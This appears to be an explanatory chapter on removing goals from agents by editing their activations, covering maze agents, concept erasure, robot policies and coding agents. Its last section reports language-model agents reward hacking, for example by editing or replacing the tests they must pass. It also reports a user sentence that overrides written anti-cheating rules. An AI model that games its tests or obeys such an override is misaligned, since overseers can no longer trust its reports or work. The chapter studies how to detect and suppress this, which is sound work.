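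Mini and colleagues could not have run this test on their mouse, because cheese has only one use for it, and nobody seems to have published such a test on any game-playing agent. Placing two pieces of cheese in an ordinary maze and subtracting the vector for one of them would take much less work. This would confirm that the edit is local, but it would not show whether the mouse can no longer see what is at that location or is just no longer drawn there.

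### Removing a direction

Subtraction takes away the same amount whether the goal is strongly active, weakly active or absent. Directional ablation, which researchers also use to test a direction found by a probe, removes only as much of the goal direction as is present. With $u=v/\lVert v\rVert$,

$$h'=h-(u\cdot h)\,u.$$

The component along $u$ is then zero, which may itself be an unusual value. If the component normally ranges from 5 to 7, the later layers have never received a 0. A mean-preserving version sets it to its average instead:

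$$h'=h-\big(u\cdot(h-\mu)\big)\,u,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation vector over some set of examples.

Suppose a layer has two activations and $v=(2,0)$, so $u=(1,0)$. If the layer's state is $(1,3)$ when the goal is weakly active and $(0,2)$ when it is absent, the average of the two states is $(0.5,2.5)$.

| State | Subtract $v$ | Ablate $u$ | Ablate $u$, keep the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
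| $(1,3)$, goal weakly active | $(-1,3)$ | $(0,3)$ | $(0.5,3)$ |
| $(0,2)$, goal absent | $(-2,2)$ | $(0,2)$ | $(0.5,2)$ |

Subtraction overshoots in both rows. If the later layers treat a negative value as the opposite of the goal, the agent may start avoiding the object. An operator can limit this by subtracting only when some signal indicates that the goal is active. Ablation leaves the goal-free state unchanged. Mean-preserving ablation gives both states the same first activation, but that value includes some of the goal. Computing $\mu$ from goal-free examples would avoid this and, in this case, give the same result as plain ablation.

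One drawback of ablation is that it removes all variation along $u$, including any unrelated to the goal. It would also be harder to apply to the mouse, since cheese in different places produces different vectors. Ablating one vector would affect only cheese near one place, and ablating them all would remove a whole set of directions, along with anything else the network stores there. The closest thing the team tried was setting all of channel 55 to zero, which reliably made the mouse seek cheese a little less and had no other visible effect.

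### Erasing what a linear probe can read

Ablation requires someone to choose a direction, whereas *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) computes the edit from labelled examples with a formula instead of iterative training. The edit guarantees that no linear probe trained on the edited activations can predict the concept better than a constant guess. Of all the edits that achieve this with a matrix multiplication and a shift, LEACE changes the activations least on average.

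Let the label $z$ be 1 when the goal object is present and 0 when it is absent. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) states the condition for success as zero covariance between the edited activations and the concept. With a two-valued label, this means that the average edited activation is the same with and without the object. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes the edit as

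$$h'=h-\Sigma^{1/2}P\,\Sigma^{+1/2}(h-\mu),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations and $\Sigma^{+1/2}$ undoes the scaling of $\Sigma^{1/2}$. Reading from the right, the formula centres the activations on their mean and rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. The projection $P$ then picks out the one direction that correlates with the label. The formula converts that component back to the original scale and subtracts it. For a two-valued label this simplifies to

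$$h'=h-\frac{v^{\top}\Sigma^{+}(h-\mu)}{v^{\top}\Sigma^{+}v}\,v,$$

where $v$ is now the average activation with the object minus the average without it. LEACE therefore moves the activations along the same kind of vector as the maze experiment did, but by an amount that depends on the state.

For example, suppose the two activations are $(s+g,\;s)$, where $s$ is something the agent needs, with variance 1, and $g$ is 2 when the goal object is present and 0 when it is absent, each half the time and independently of $s$. Again $v=(2,0)$. Directional ablation gives $(0,s)$, which destroys the copy of $s$ in the first activation, on which a later layer might depend. The LEACE formula gives $(s+1,\;s)$ whether or not the goal object is present. It uses the second activation to separate $s$ from $g$ in the first, and replaces only $g$ with its mean, 1.

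An engineer fits LEACE on labelled examples and can then apply it to new ones without labels. If the label is available at every step, the paper gives a still smaller edit, which for a two-valued label amounts to

$$h'=h-v\,(z-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of examples with the object present. Apart from the constant shift $pv$, this subtracts $v$ when the object is there and does nothing when it is not.

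The guarantee has a gap that matters for an agent, because it holds only on average over all the examples. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes this from erasure within each group of examples that share a value of some other task variable. For the mouse, fitting LEACE on "cheese present" across all mazes would remove the average difference that cheese makes. But in mazes with cheese on the left, the patch on the left would still reveal the cheese's position.

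The guarantee is also limited to linear probes. Suppose an activation is 0 when the goal object is absent and either 1 or −1, equally often, when it is present. Both averages are 0, so the condition for linear erasure already holds, but a probe that takes the absolute value can always tell the two cases apart. The network's later layers are nonlinear and could do the same. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) tested LEACE on 13 language models and three concepts, including the gender of the person a text describes. After erasure, newly trained nonlinear probes still beat the majority guess by about 19 percentage points on average.

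A method called SPLINCE protects retained tasks by adding the condition that the covariance between the activations and a task label stay the same. The edit can't meet both conditions if the goal and the task correlate with the activations along exactly the same direction, because it would have to both remove and keep that direction.

### What perfect erasure must cost

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much an edit can keep if it leaves no information about the concept for any reader, linear or not. Let $X$ be the original activations, $X'$ the edited ones and $A$ the concept. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, and the mutual information $I$ measures how many bits one quantity reveals about another. Since the edit works from $X$ alone,

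$$I(X';X)=I(X';A)+I(X';X\mid A).$$

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero, which leaves

$$I(X';X)=I(X';X\mid A)\;\le\;H(X\mid A)=H(X)-I(X;A).$$

To remove all information about a concept, an edit must lose at least as many bits as the activations contained about that concept. This is one bit if the concept has two equally likely values and the correct one can always be determined from the activations. If the edit loses fewer bits than this, some information about the concept must remain, and each further bit the edit keeps raises the minimum that remains by one bit.

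One bit is very little compared with what 32,768 activations can hold, but the bound doesn't measure how useful the lost information is. If the cheese were always beside a door, an edit that removed all information about the cheese's position would also have to remove the door's position, and a mouse that needed the door would do worse. The proof assumes that the activations take finitely many values and that no value occurs both with and without the concept. Even when both assumptions hold, no edit can reach the bound for some data.

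Perfect erasure requires the whole distribution of edited activations, not just the average, to be the same for every value of the concept. Replacing every activation vector with the same constant would achieve this but make the network useless. To preserve as much of the original activations as possible, the edit has to treat the vectors for each value differently, so it must first identify which value each vector corresponds to. Saillenfest (2026) points out in *MUtE* that real activations for different values overlap, so the edit will misclassify some vectors, and shows that these errors prevent exact erasure.

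His analysis also connects erasure to the cheese vector. An edit that keeps the maximum maps a state with cheese and its cheese-free counterpart to the same point, so moving to that point and then out to the counterpart converts one state into the other. Subtracting the cheese vector is the simplest attempt at this conversion because it assumes the counterpart is always the same distance away in the same direction.

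### Keeping edits close to natural activations

An edit can also do damage by producing activations that the network never produces by itself. Avitan and colleagues suggest that natural activations occupy a thin, curved region of the space of all possible activations, and that an edit should stay in that region. Their method works on each activation vector $x$ as follows:

1. Train a nonlinear probe to read the concept, and find the direction in which a change in $x$ would most affect the probe's answer.
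2. Find the natural activations nearest to $x$ and the main directions in which they vary.
3. Keep only the part of the probe's direction that lies along those, give more weight to the ones with more natural variation, and scale the result to length one. Call it $\hat u$.
4. Move $x$ a limited distance:

$$x'=x-\lambda(\hat u\cdot x)\,\hat u,\qquad \lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon r,$$

where $r$ is the average distance to the neighbours and $\varepsilon$ a small fraction. Then they repeat the process and retrain the probe every eight rounds, because a new probe may find traces that the old one missed. With $\lambda=1$, each move is a directional ablation, but with a direction chosen for that particular state.

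They allowed each method a fixed loss of accuracy on a related concept, such as a person's profession when the target was gender. After their best version, which first applies LEACE and a similar correction, nonlinear probes were 0 to 1.6 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common class, depending on the allowance. Without the restriction to natural directions, the gap was about 6 to 10 points. When the allowance was one point, the restricted version stayed within it in 33 of 39 cases, compared with 20 for the unrestricted one. These results support the restriction, at least for erasing information from stored activations.

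It is less clear how useful this method would be for a deployed agent. It took about eight minutes to erase gender on a fast processor, and it searches for neighbours again in every round for every activation vector it edits. An agent would have to repeat this process at every step. Avitan and colleagues expect their argument to apply to steering vectors too, but they measured success with probes rather than by inserting the edited activations into a running model.

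The idea may still explain why subtracting the cheese vector did so little harm. On the starting square, the subtraction produces exactly the activations of a cheese-free maze, which are natural. Adding random numbers of the same size almost certainly produces unnatural activations, and that edit severely disrupted the mouse's behaviour.

### When the information is gone but the decision remains

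Even if no probe can find the concept in the edited layer, the agent's decisions may still depend on it. A probe tests one set of activations, and the information may have reached the output by another route. In an agent with memory, an earlier step may already have used the information to form a plan.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied this problem in image classifiers that rely on misleading cues. For example, some had learned to identify birds partly by whether the background was land or water. The researchers ran each classifier on an image and on a copy without the cue. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy, and measured

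$$W=\frac{\text{original score}-\text{score after the replacement}}{\text{original score}-\text{score without the cue}},$$

where the score is the classifier's support for its original answer. A value of 1 means that the replacement removes the cue's whole effect on the answer, and 0 means that it removes none.

In 80% to 89% of examples, depending on the classifier and the images, traces of the cue spread to other locations before $W$ fell. In 86% to 93% of examples, $W$ eventually fell and stayed low, typically a little under two thirds of the way through the network. After that point, replacing everything at the cue's location hardly changed the answer. Probing that location would have revealed nothing of the cue, even though the classifier still used it.

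These networks were classifiers, not agents, and the replacement covered only part of each layer. Mini and colleagues edited a whole layer with no route around it, so traces in other locations could not bypass the edit in the same way. But an engineer who switches off only the activations where a goal object appears could easily miss traces that have already spread to other locations, particularly in a deep layer.

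An engineer could also make the opposite mistake, because a probe can read information that an agent does not use. If an edit removed the motive but left perception alone, an engineer who relied on a probe would reject it, even though a retained task might need the information it preserved.

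## Switching off single features in robot policies

The maze mouse had only one task, so Mini and colleagues could not check whether subtracting the cheese vector would spare other tasks. Robot policies make this check possible because a single network may put bowls on plates, open drawers and turn on stoves. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) split the activations of two VLA policies into features and switched them off one at a time. Switching off a feature often stopped the robot from completing a task, but it harmed other tasks about as much.

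### Fitting a sparse autoencoder

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that single activations make poor targets because of superposition. A policy represents far more quantities than a layer has activations, so each activation mixes several quantities, and one quantity, such as what the gripper should do, is spread over several activations.

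A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. From an activation vector $h$ it computes

$$z=\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder computes a value $z_i$ for each feature, and TopK sets all but the $k$ largest values to zero. The decoder reconstructs $h$ by summing the active features' fixed directions $d_i$, each scaled by $z_i$. Training reduces the reconstruction error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$ without changing the policy's weights. Jin and colleagues used activations from 50 rollouts per task in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of household tasks, and kept about 64 features active per vector. For OpenVLA, one of their two policies, the autoencoder had 32,768 features for activation vectors with 4,096 entries.

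A policy can fail at many tasks even when its activations are reconstructed closely. In layer 31 of OpenVLA, the reconstruction captured 99.5% of the variance in the activations, but the policy completed only 34.8% of tasks when it ran on them, compared with 68.0% normally. With reconstructions in the three earlier layers tested, it completed almost none. OpenVLA builds each action by choosing seven values, each from 256 options, so a small error can make it choose the wrong value, which then affects what the camera shows next. The other policy, π0.5, outputs continuous movements and performed almost as well with reconstructed activations as it did normally.

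To avoid this damage, Jin and colleagues kept the original activations and added only the change they wanted. Scaling feature $i$ by a factor $\alpha$ gives

$$h'=h+(\alpha-1)\,z_i\,d_i.$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ removes the feature's whole contribution and preserves whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. This edit changes nothing when the feature is inactive, whereas subtracting the cheese vector changes the activations by the same amount at every step.

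### Matching a feature to a grasp

In a language model, researchers can often guess what a feature represents by reading the text that activates it. A robot policy outputs movements, so Jin and colleagues looked for features that change at recognisable moments in a rollout:

1. They reduced the path of the robot's hand to a few waypoints joined by straight lines.
2. They grouped waypoints from different rollouts of the same task by camera image, hand position, gripper state and progress through the task. They kept the groups that occurred in at least half of the rollouts. Each group is an event, such as grasping or releasing an object.
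3. They followed each feature's activity from five steps before an event to five steps after, and compared it with three templates: a pulse, a step up and a step down.
4. They averaged the scores over rollouts and events, and tested the features with the highest scores.

For a template $q$ and an event at step $t$, the score is

$$s=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{\delta=-5}^{5}q(\delta)\,z_{t+\delta}\Big).$$

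The values of $q$ add up to zero, so a feature that is constantly active scores zero. For comparison, Jin and colleagues also ranked features by their average activity, either near events or over whole rollouts, and picked some at random. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sorts features by whether they are associated with failed or successful rollouts, instead of using events.

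The event method can miss a switch from one object to another if the hand's path stays the same. It also raises a feature's score for responding to a grasp without lowering it if the feature responds to every other grasp too. Putting the bowl on the stove and putting it on the plate both start with picking it up, so a feature that scores highly on one task may be just as necessary for the other.

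### What zeroing does to task success

Jin and colleagues zeroed the selected features one at a time, each for whole rollouts. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over the selected features.

| Layer edited | No edit | Event-aligned features | Most active features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 vision-language part, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
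| π0.5 action part, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

Matching features to events clearly helped in OpenVLA, where switching off the top three features caused nearly all of the drop. In π0.5, no single feature mattered much in the part that processes images and text, but almost any highly ranked feature was essential in the part that generates movements.

They then tested whether the effect was local to one task. For 30 events from one suite, they took the highest-scoring feature and suppressed it both on the task the event came from (the target task) and on a different task. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 percentage points on the target task and 17.3 on the other, leaving about 0.68 and 0.70 of the original success rates. In π0.5's action part, where they used $\alpha=0.7$ because zeroing would have stopped everything, success fell by 24.0 points on the target task and 26.9 on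 the other. Jin and colleagues concluded that many of these features take part in reaching, grasping and releasing generally. Suppressing such features does not amount to removing a goal, although a ranking that penalised activity in other tasks might find more specific ones.

The features are not unique either. When Jin and colleagues trained autoencoders from different random starting points, any two shared at most two of their top five features. In π0.5's action part, partly suppressing the selected feature cut success from 99.0% to 77.0%. Edits of equal size along directions found without an autoencoder also reduced success, to 79.5% for a direction found by principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variation, and to 89.0% for a random direction.

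A feature can be weakened instead of zeroed, but the range between no effect and collapse is narrow. When one feature in π0.5's action part was halved, the robot still put a bowl on the stove in 29 of 30 trials, but when it was zeroed, the robot failed every trial. In language models, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* that partial suppression usually removed a concept more precisely than zeroing. Their method multiplies an activation $x$ by $1-p(c\mid x)$, where $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that a value like $x$ comes from the target concept $c$, and leaves unusual values unchanged. This method might work on a robot's grasp feature if the feature's level differed between the target task and the others, but it can't separate tasks if the levels are the same.

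### A test on a real arm

Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 to move a real robot arm towards red or yellow chips. They first tried Häon and colleagues' older value-vector method, which finds directions in the network's weights that resemble chosen words. They added directions matching "red" or "yellow" while instructing the robot only to approach the chips, and ran each condition ten times. The arm did not move consistently towards the matching colour, and the results overlapped with those from random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better.

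Ten runs can rule out only a large effect. These vectors also acted on the vision-language part of π0.5, where zeroing a single feature did little in simulation, so their location may partly explain the lack of a clear effect.

Scaling autoencoder features in the action part affected the arm's movement. In layer 17, stronger suppression left the arm farther from the chips named in the instruction, while the effects in earlier layers were noisier. Jin and colleagues tested only a limited range of scales because a badly tuned edit could cause large movements and endanger people nearby. The robot may still have been trying to reach the red chips when it stayed away from them, and the team did not claim reliable control over which colour it approached.

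### Whole rollouts and short windows

Jin and colleagues tested how much timing matters on three tasks from each of the four LIBERO suites, using 15 starting states per task from which the unedited π0.5 had succeeded. For each task, they zeroed one event-aligned feature in layer 17 of the action part for different lengths of time.

| When the feature was zeroed | Average success |
|---|---|
| Last 10 steps before the usual completion | 83.9% |
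| Last 30 steps | 71.1% |
| An earlier 30 steps, when the feature was most active | 58.3% |
| Whole rollout | 16.7% |
| Random feature, last 30 steps | 91.7% |

Zeroing the feature throughout reduced success to zero in ten of the twelve tasks. In the other two, no edit had any effect.

A persistent edit may do so much harm because each action changes what the robot observes next. If the edit moves the hand slightly off course, the next camera image is a little unlike those in training, so the next action is less reliable and the robot drifts into unfamiliar situations. Jin and colleagues suggest this explanation, but their experiment doesn't isolate it, and a longer edit also covers more moments when the task needs the feature. Timing matters even when the length is the same, as the two 30-step windows show, but which window does less harm depends on the task. In one task, success was zero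 with the early window and 46.7% with the late one. In another, it was 80.0% with the early window and 33.3% with the late one.

The short edits disturbed the robot less but usually let it finish the task. The only edit that reliably stopped the task was also the most likely to push the robot into unfamiliar states.

### Deciding during the run

One response is to let the robot's current behaviour determine when the edit applies. *SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with one feature per task. The method is designed to raise task success, not to remove a goal, but it is the most developed example of an edit that switches itself on and off.

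Before deployment, they record 24 rollouts of a task and label each a success or a failure. For every candidate feature, they look at readings of its activity three at a time and note only their order, such as rising throughout or rising and then falling. Each rollout then has a profile of how often each order occurs. They choose the feature that maximises

$$2\,\bar d^{\,SF}-\bar d^{\,SS}-\bar d^{\,FF},$$

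where $\bar d^{\,SF}$ is the average distance between the profiles of successful and failed rollouts, and the other terms are the average distances within each group. The best feature therefore behaves differently in successes and failures but similarly within each.

During a new run, the program changes the robot's activations only when two gates are open. The first opens once the robot has acted long enough for a meaningful comparison with the recorded profiles. The second opens only if the current profile is closer to the failures than to the successes. The program then tries a range of positive and negative strengths, picks the strength $\alpha_t$ that should bring the profile closest to the successes, and adds $\alpha_t d$ to the activations, where $d$ is the feature's direction.

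The method raised π0.5's average success from 69.0% to 77.7% on nine simulated tasks and from 31.1% to 52.2% on three real-robot tasks. On another set of eight tasks, the unedited policy succeeded 23.6% of the time and the full method 36.1%, but removing both gates reduced success to 22.4%. Waiting for a fixed 10 or 20 decisions before steering gave less than 25%.

Other results also suggest that unconditional edits are risky. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that fixed edits degrade a robot's performance. It uses feedback controllers to adjust the edits instead, but its best controller needs training for each task. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) reweights activations gently instead of overwriting them. Zhou and colleagues tested one version of COAST, which raised average success in one simulated benchmark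 but lowered it on the real robot from 31.1% to 21.1%.

An engineer might adapt SteerAct to suppress a goal by labelling rollouts according to whether the robot pursued it. The rollouts without the goal would have to show the robot doing something else competently. If they were just failures, the method would steer the robot towards dropping objects and missing grasps. Zhou and colleagues did not try this.

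Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Dict*, come closer to the purpose of removing unwanted behaviour. They find a direction for each of many concepts, such as a knife or gasoline, by running the policy on sentences that mention it. At run time they write the activations as a sparse sum of these directions with coefficients $z_i$, and compute the risk score

$$s(h)=\sum_i w_i\,|z_i|,$$

where a language model has set the weights $w_i$ according to how dangerous each concept is. Only when $s(h)$ exceeds a threshold do they shrink the riskiest coefficients. They report that this cut the success of attacks by over 70% while the robots still did their ordinary tasks. The edit acts on concepts, however, many of them objects, so it raises the same question as the cheese vector: whether it removes a motive or hides an object. One of their own example sentences asks the robot to move a gasoline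 can away from a heater, which is a task it could hardly do without representing gasoline.

### Robots that act without an instruction

Withdrawing the instruction may not stop a robot from doing a task, though it seems simpler than switching off a feature. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested six trained policies in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks. Given an empty instruction, every policy started moving in all 200 of its rollouts, and five completed one of the tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of their rollouts. The sixth, SmolVLA, completed almost no tasks, but in 198 rollouts the stove was the first object it touched.

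Each policy tended toward different tasks. π0.5 most often put the bowl on the plate, and it did the same when the instruction was "do something" or "xxx". If that were the goal to suppress, the robot would still pursue it after an operator stopped asking for it. Similarly, when Jin and colleagues gave π0.5 an unrelated instruction that involved no handling of objects, it still put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 rollouts.

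Jang and colleagues trace the problem to training, where every example pairs an instruction with a movement and some datasets leave out the moments when the robot stands still, so the policy never learns to wait. The instruction does influence which task the policy performs. Two of the policies, both versions of GR00T, carried out a different named task in 92% and 96% of rollouts. But when told to do something impossible, such as "eat the cream cheese", they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of rollouts.

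The team compared three remedies. The first was to put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction. The second was a gate that compares the policy's first planned movements under the given instruction with those under an empty one. It holds the arm still for the whole rollout unless the difference exceeds what random variation usually produces. The third was to fine-tune one policy to stay still when the instruction named no task, which they did three times from different random seeds. In the table, the arm counts as still only if it moved less than 5 cm, touched nothing and completed nothing.

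| Remedy | Arm still when no task was named | Success on real instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None, six policies | 0% | 75.5–96.0% |
| Added sentence, six policies | 0% | 1.0–96.0% |
| Gate, five policies | 96.0–100% | 67.5–97.0% |
| Gate, π0.5 | 66.0–100% | 73.5% |
| Fine-tuning, seed 0 | 87.5–100% | 95.0% |
| Fine-tuning, seed 1 | 1.0–57.0% | 91.5% |
| Fine-tuning, seed 2 | 25.0–81.0% | 94.0% |

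The added sentence did not stop any of the policies from doing unrequested tasks. In three policies it made such behavior more common, and SmolVLA's success on real instructions fell from 75.5% to 1.0%. The policies apparently used the sentence as a cue for which task to do.

The gate was the best remedy that needed no training, but on π0.5 it blocked 22% of real instructions and let through 34% of the "xxx" rollouts. It also runs only once, at the start. When no task was named, the fine-tuned policies never completed one and almost never touched anything, but in two of the three the arm often drifted. They still completed a task in 66% to 70% of rollouts when the instruction named an object that was absent.

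None of these remedies removes a particular goal. The gate checks only whether the instruction changes the robot's first movements, so an instruction to pursue the target goal would normally pass. The gate could supplement a feature edit by handling cases where nobody has asked the robot for anything.

### A missing goal or a broken movement

A success rate counts a robot as failing whether it has stopped pursuing the target task or is unable to move properly. *DeRail* (2026) illustrates the difference. Changing the instruction led one policy to pick up an object that belonged to another task, though it still handled the object competently. Interfering with vision made a policy's gripper keep moving to the right without doing anything recognisable.

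Most failures in the feature experiments look like the second kind. In one π0.5 task, the unedited robot finished in 97 steps, but when one feature was zeroed, its arm became unstable and it ran out of time at 220 steps. In an OpenVLA task, the edited robot failed to locate, grasp and place a packet of cream cheese. The equal losses on other tasks also suggest failures of the second kind.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, measure more directly whether a robot has given up one task or lost the ability to act. They studied policies that had been trained further to give up a task, and recorded task success, dropped objects and commands that hit the controller's limits. One method, which trains the policy to do worse at the forbidden task, cut success on it from 99.7% to 12.2%. But the robot had lost the ability to act. Its commands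 hit the limits in every rollout, and it completed none of the other tasks in the two suites where the researchers tracked them during training. Their own method, which teaches the robot to hold still during the forbidden task, reduced success on that task to 1.3% with no recorded drops or extreme commands, and kept success on other tasks at 96.9% and 93.1% in those two suites.

They measured success on the forbidden task by letting the original policy begin it and then handing control to the retrained one. The retrained policy did the other tasks from the start. Some policies that never turned on a forbidden stove from the usual starting position did so in every rollout when they took over halfway. Jin and colleagues' short windows are a similar test of feature edits, because the edit begins when the task is already under way. When the edit began with 30 steps to go, the robot still finished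 71.1% of the time, so an edit that appears to remove a goal when applied from the start may not stop a robot that has already picked up the bowl.

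## Steering language-model agents away from reward hacking

Switching off a robot's features usually harmed its other tasks as much as the target task. Steering has worked better on language-model agents, which write text, run commands and edit files. Reward hacking is the unwanted tendency that researchers have studied most in these agents at run time. An agent reward hacks when it scores well on the measure used to judge a task without doing the task. For example, a coding agent might edit the tests that its program is supposed to pass.

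### A goal, a habit or a reaction to failure

Ward and colleagues' test for intention helps classify the behaviour of a coding agent that edits the tests it is meant to pass. Suppose the tests were certain to pass whatever the agent did. If the agent then left them alone, passing them was its goal and editing them was a means. If it still edited them, the editing is either a habit or a goal in itself. An agent might also cheat only after honest attempts have failed. The distinction between means and goal matters when deciding what to suppress. A coding agent that no longer tries to pass tests is useless, so the engineer usually wants to remove the forbidden means and keep the goal.

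Training experiments suggest that failure at the intended task plays a large part in the development of reward hacking. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small language models on programming problems, and let them overwrite the function that tested their code. At first the models often rewrote the tests, but their own programs failed the new checks. After about ten training steps they switched to trying to solve the problems honestly, with little success. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always passed. On easier problems, one of the models kept solving them honestly and never went back to rewriting tests. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, both models returned to cheating sooner.

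This happened over many weight updates, so it shows how agents learn to hack when they rarely earn reward honestly, not how a trained agent reacts to failure within a single run.

### Extracting a direction from hacking and honest runs

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) looked for a hacking direction in Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight language model. They used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests have been corrupted so that no legitimate solution can pass them. The 103 rollouts ran for up to 120 turns and averaged about three hours each, and 42 of them ended in a hack.

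A second language model labelled the sentences in which the agent was hacking and those in which it explicitly declined to. Meek and colleagues used 24 of the hacking rollouts to compute one vector for each kind of sentence:

$$v_C=\frac{1}{|R_C|}\sum_{r\in R_C}\big[\mu_r(S_C)-\mu_r(\neg S_C)\big],\qquad C\in\{\text{hack},\text{decline}\}.$$

Here $R_C$ is the set of rollouts that contain such sentences, $\mu_r(S_C)$ is the average activation vector over those sentences in rollout $r$, and $\mu_r(\neg S_C)$ is the average over the rest of the agent's reasoning in the same rollout. Comparing sentences within a rollout keeps differences between tasks out of the result.

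The two vectors partly agree, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Both kinds of sentence tend to come at a decision, shortly before the agent acts. To remove what they share, the team scaled each vector to length one, written $\hat v$, and took the difference:

$$u=\frac{\hat v_{\text{hack}}-\hat v_{\text{decline}}}{\lVert \hat v_{\text{hack}}-\hat v_{\text{decline}}\rVert}.$$

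The difference of two vectors of equal length is perpendicular to their sum, so $u$ has no component along the direction they share.

The direction $u$ still reflects more than hacking. The agent often declined a hack just before it submitted a failing program, so moving the activations against $u$ also moves them somewhat towards those of an agent that is about to act. The edit may therefore reduce hacking partly by making the agent more likely to give up and submit.

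Meek and colleagues built two other kinds of vector. They optimized the first by gradient descent, without changing the model's weights, to make 108 of the agent's hacking sentences less likely and a few honest ones, such as "I should not cheat here", more likely. For the second, they gave the agent written rules against reward hacking and compared its activations while it cited the rules with its activations during the rest of its reasoning.

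### Using one direction as alarm and correction

An operator can subtract a hacking direction $d$ from the activations $h$ at every step, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese vector, or only when a monitoring score $m$ passes a threshold $\theta$:

$$h'=\begin{cases}h-\alpha d & \text{if } m>\theta,\\ h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The score can be anything that gives warning of a hack. Meek and colleagues used the projection $p=u\cdot h$, which measures how far the activations point in the hacking direction, and let its size determine the size of the correction:

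$$h'=h-\max(0,\;p-\tau)\,u.$$

Activation capping subtracts only the part of the projection that exceeds a cap $\tau$. If $\tau$ is 3 and the projection is 5, the edit subtracts $2u$; if the projection is 2, it does nothing. The same direction is therefore used both to detect a likely hack and to correct the activations. Just before a hack, the projection often swung sharply from one token (a word or part of a word) to the next. The team took this as a sign that brief peaks might predict hacking better than a high average, and capping removes those peaks.

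Using the same projection for the alarm and the correction takes little compute, since it needs only one dot product per token, but it has two drawbacks. The projection never exceeds $\tau$ after the correction, so an operator who wants a record of attempted hacks has to read the projection beforehand. Both the alarm and the correction also miss any hack that doesn't move the agent's activations along $u$, though a separate monitor that reads the agent's commands could still catch it.

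### Hack rates before and after

Meek and colleagues tested four interventions: the written rules alone, the direction $u$, the optimised vectors and the vectors for citing the rules. They ran 30 impossible tasks twice each to measure hacking, and the original, solvable versions of the same tasks to measure ability. The table shows some of the settings. "Honest submission" means the agent handed in a genuine attempt at an impossible task.

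| Intervention | Hacked | Honest submission | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| $u$, capped at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| $u$, subtracted at every token (strength 6) | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Optimised vector, capped at −12 | 0% | 75% | 65% |
| Optimised vector, added at every token (strength 16) | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Rule-citing vector, added only when its projection is low | 10% | 58% | 73% |
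| Rule-citing vector, added at every token (strength 8) | 3% | 80% | 72% |

The fall in hacking is far larger than chance would explain, but the differences in ability could be due to chance. With 60 runs per setting, the 90% confidence interval for the unedited agent's solve rate runs from 65% to 83%, which is too wide to tell whether the best vector improved the agent's coding or slightly harmed it. At the neighbouring strengths of 12 and 20, the same vector gave solve rates of 77% and 72%.

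These results show no clear advantage for capping over constant steering, although capping changes fewer tokens and was expected to do less damage. Constant subtraction of $u$ eliminated hacking without measurable damage. By contrast, steering helped Zhou and colleagues' robots only when the gates were in place. A coding agent may tolerate constant steering better because it can reread the file it has just edited.

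The written rules worked about as well as the vectors, but Meek and colleagues still argue for steering activations because instructions are easier to undo. In one sentence added to the user's message, they told the agent that its only goal was to make the tests pass and that any rule in the way did not apply. This removed most of the improvement from the written rules. They didn't try the same sentence on a steered agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether steering would have held up better.

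The most effective vector is also the hardest to interpret. The words that $u$ most promotes include "trick" and "disguise", while the optimised vectors promote numerals, punctuation and unrelated fragments. An engineer who chose the best-scoring vector would therefore know the least about what else it might change.

### Transfer to other domains

Meek and colleagues tested whether the coding vectors apply more widely, using 309 written requests from *School of Reward Hacks*, a collection of tasks outside programming that can be gamed. Without an edit, the model gamed 42% of them and gave degenerate answers to 4%. Subtracting $u$ reduced gaming to 28%, with 1% of answers degenerate. The optimised vector from the coding tasks reduced gaming to 23%, and a new optimised vector reduced it to 6%, but 11% of answers were degenerate with each.

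Activations in the new domain had a different range, so transferring the vectors required new strengths and thresholds, which the team chose using another 91 examples. They also optimised the best vector again, using honest sentences that no longer mentioned submitting code. A deployed agent that moved between domains would need either separate settings for each or one setting that worked tolerably in all of them.

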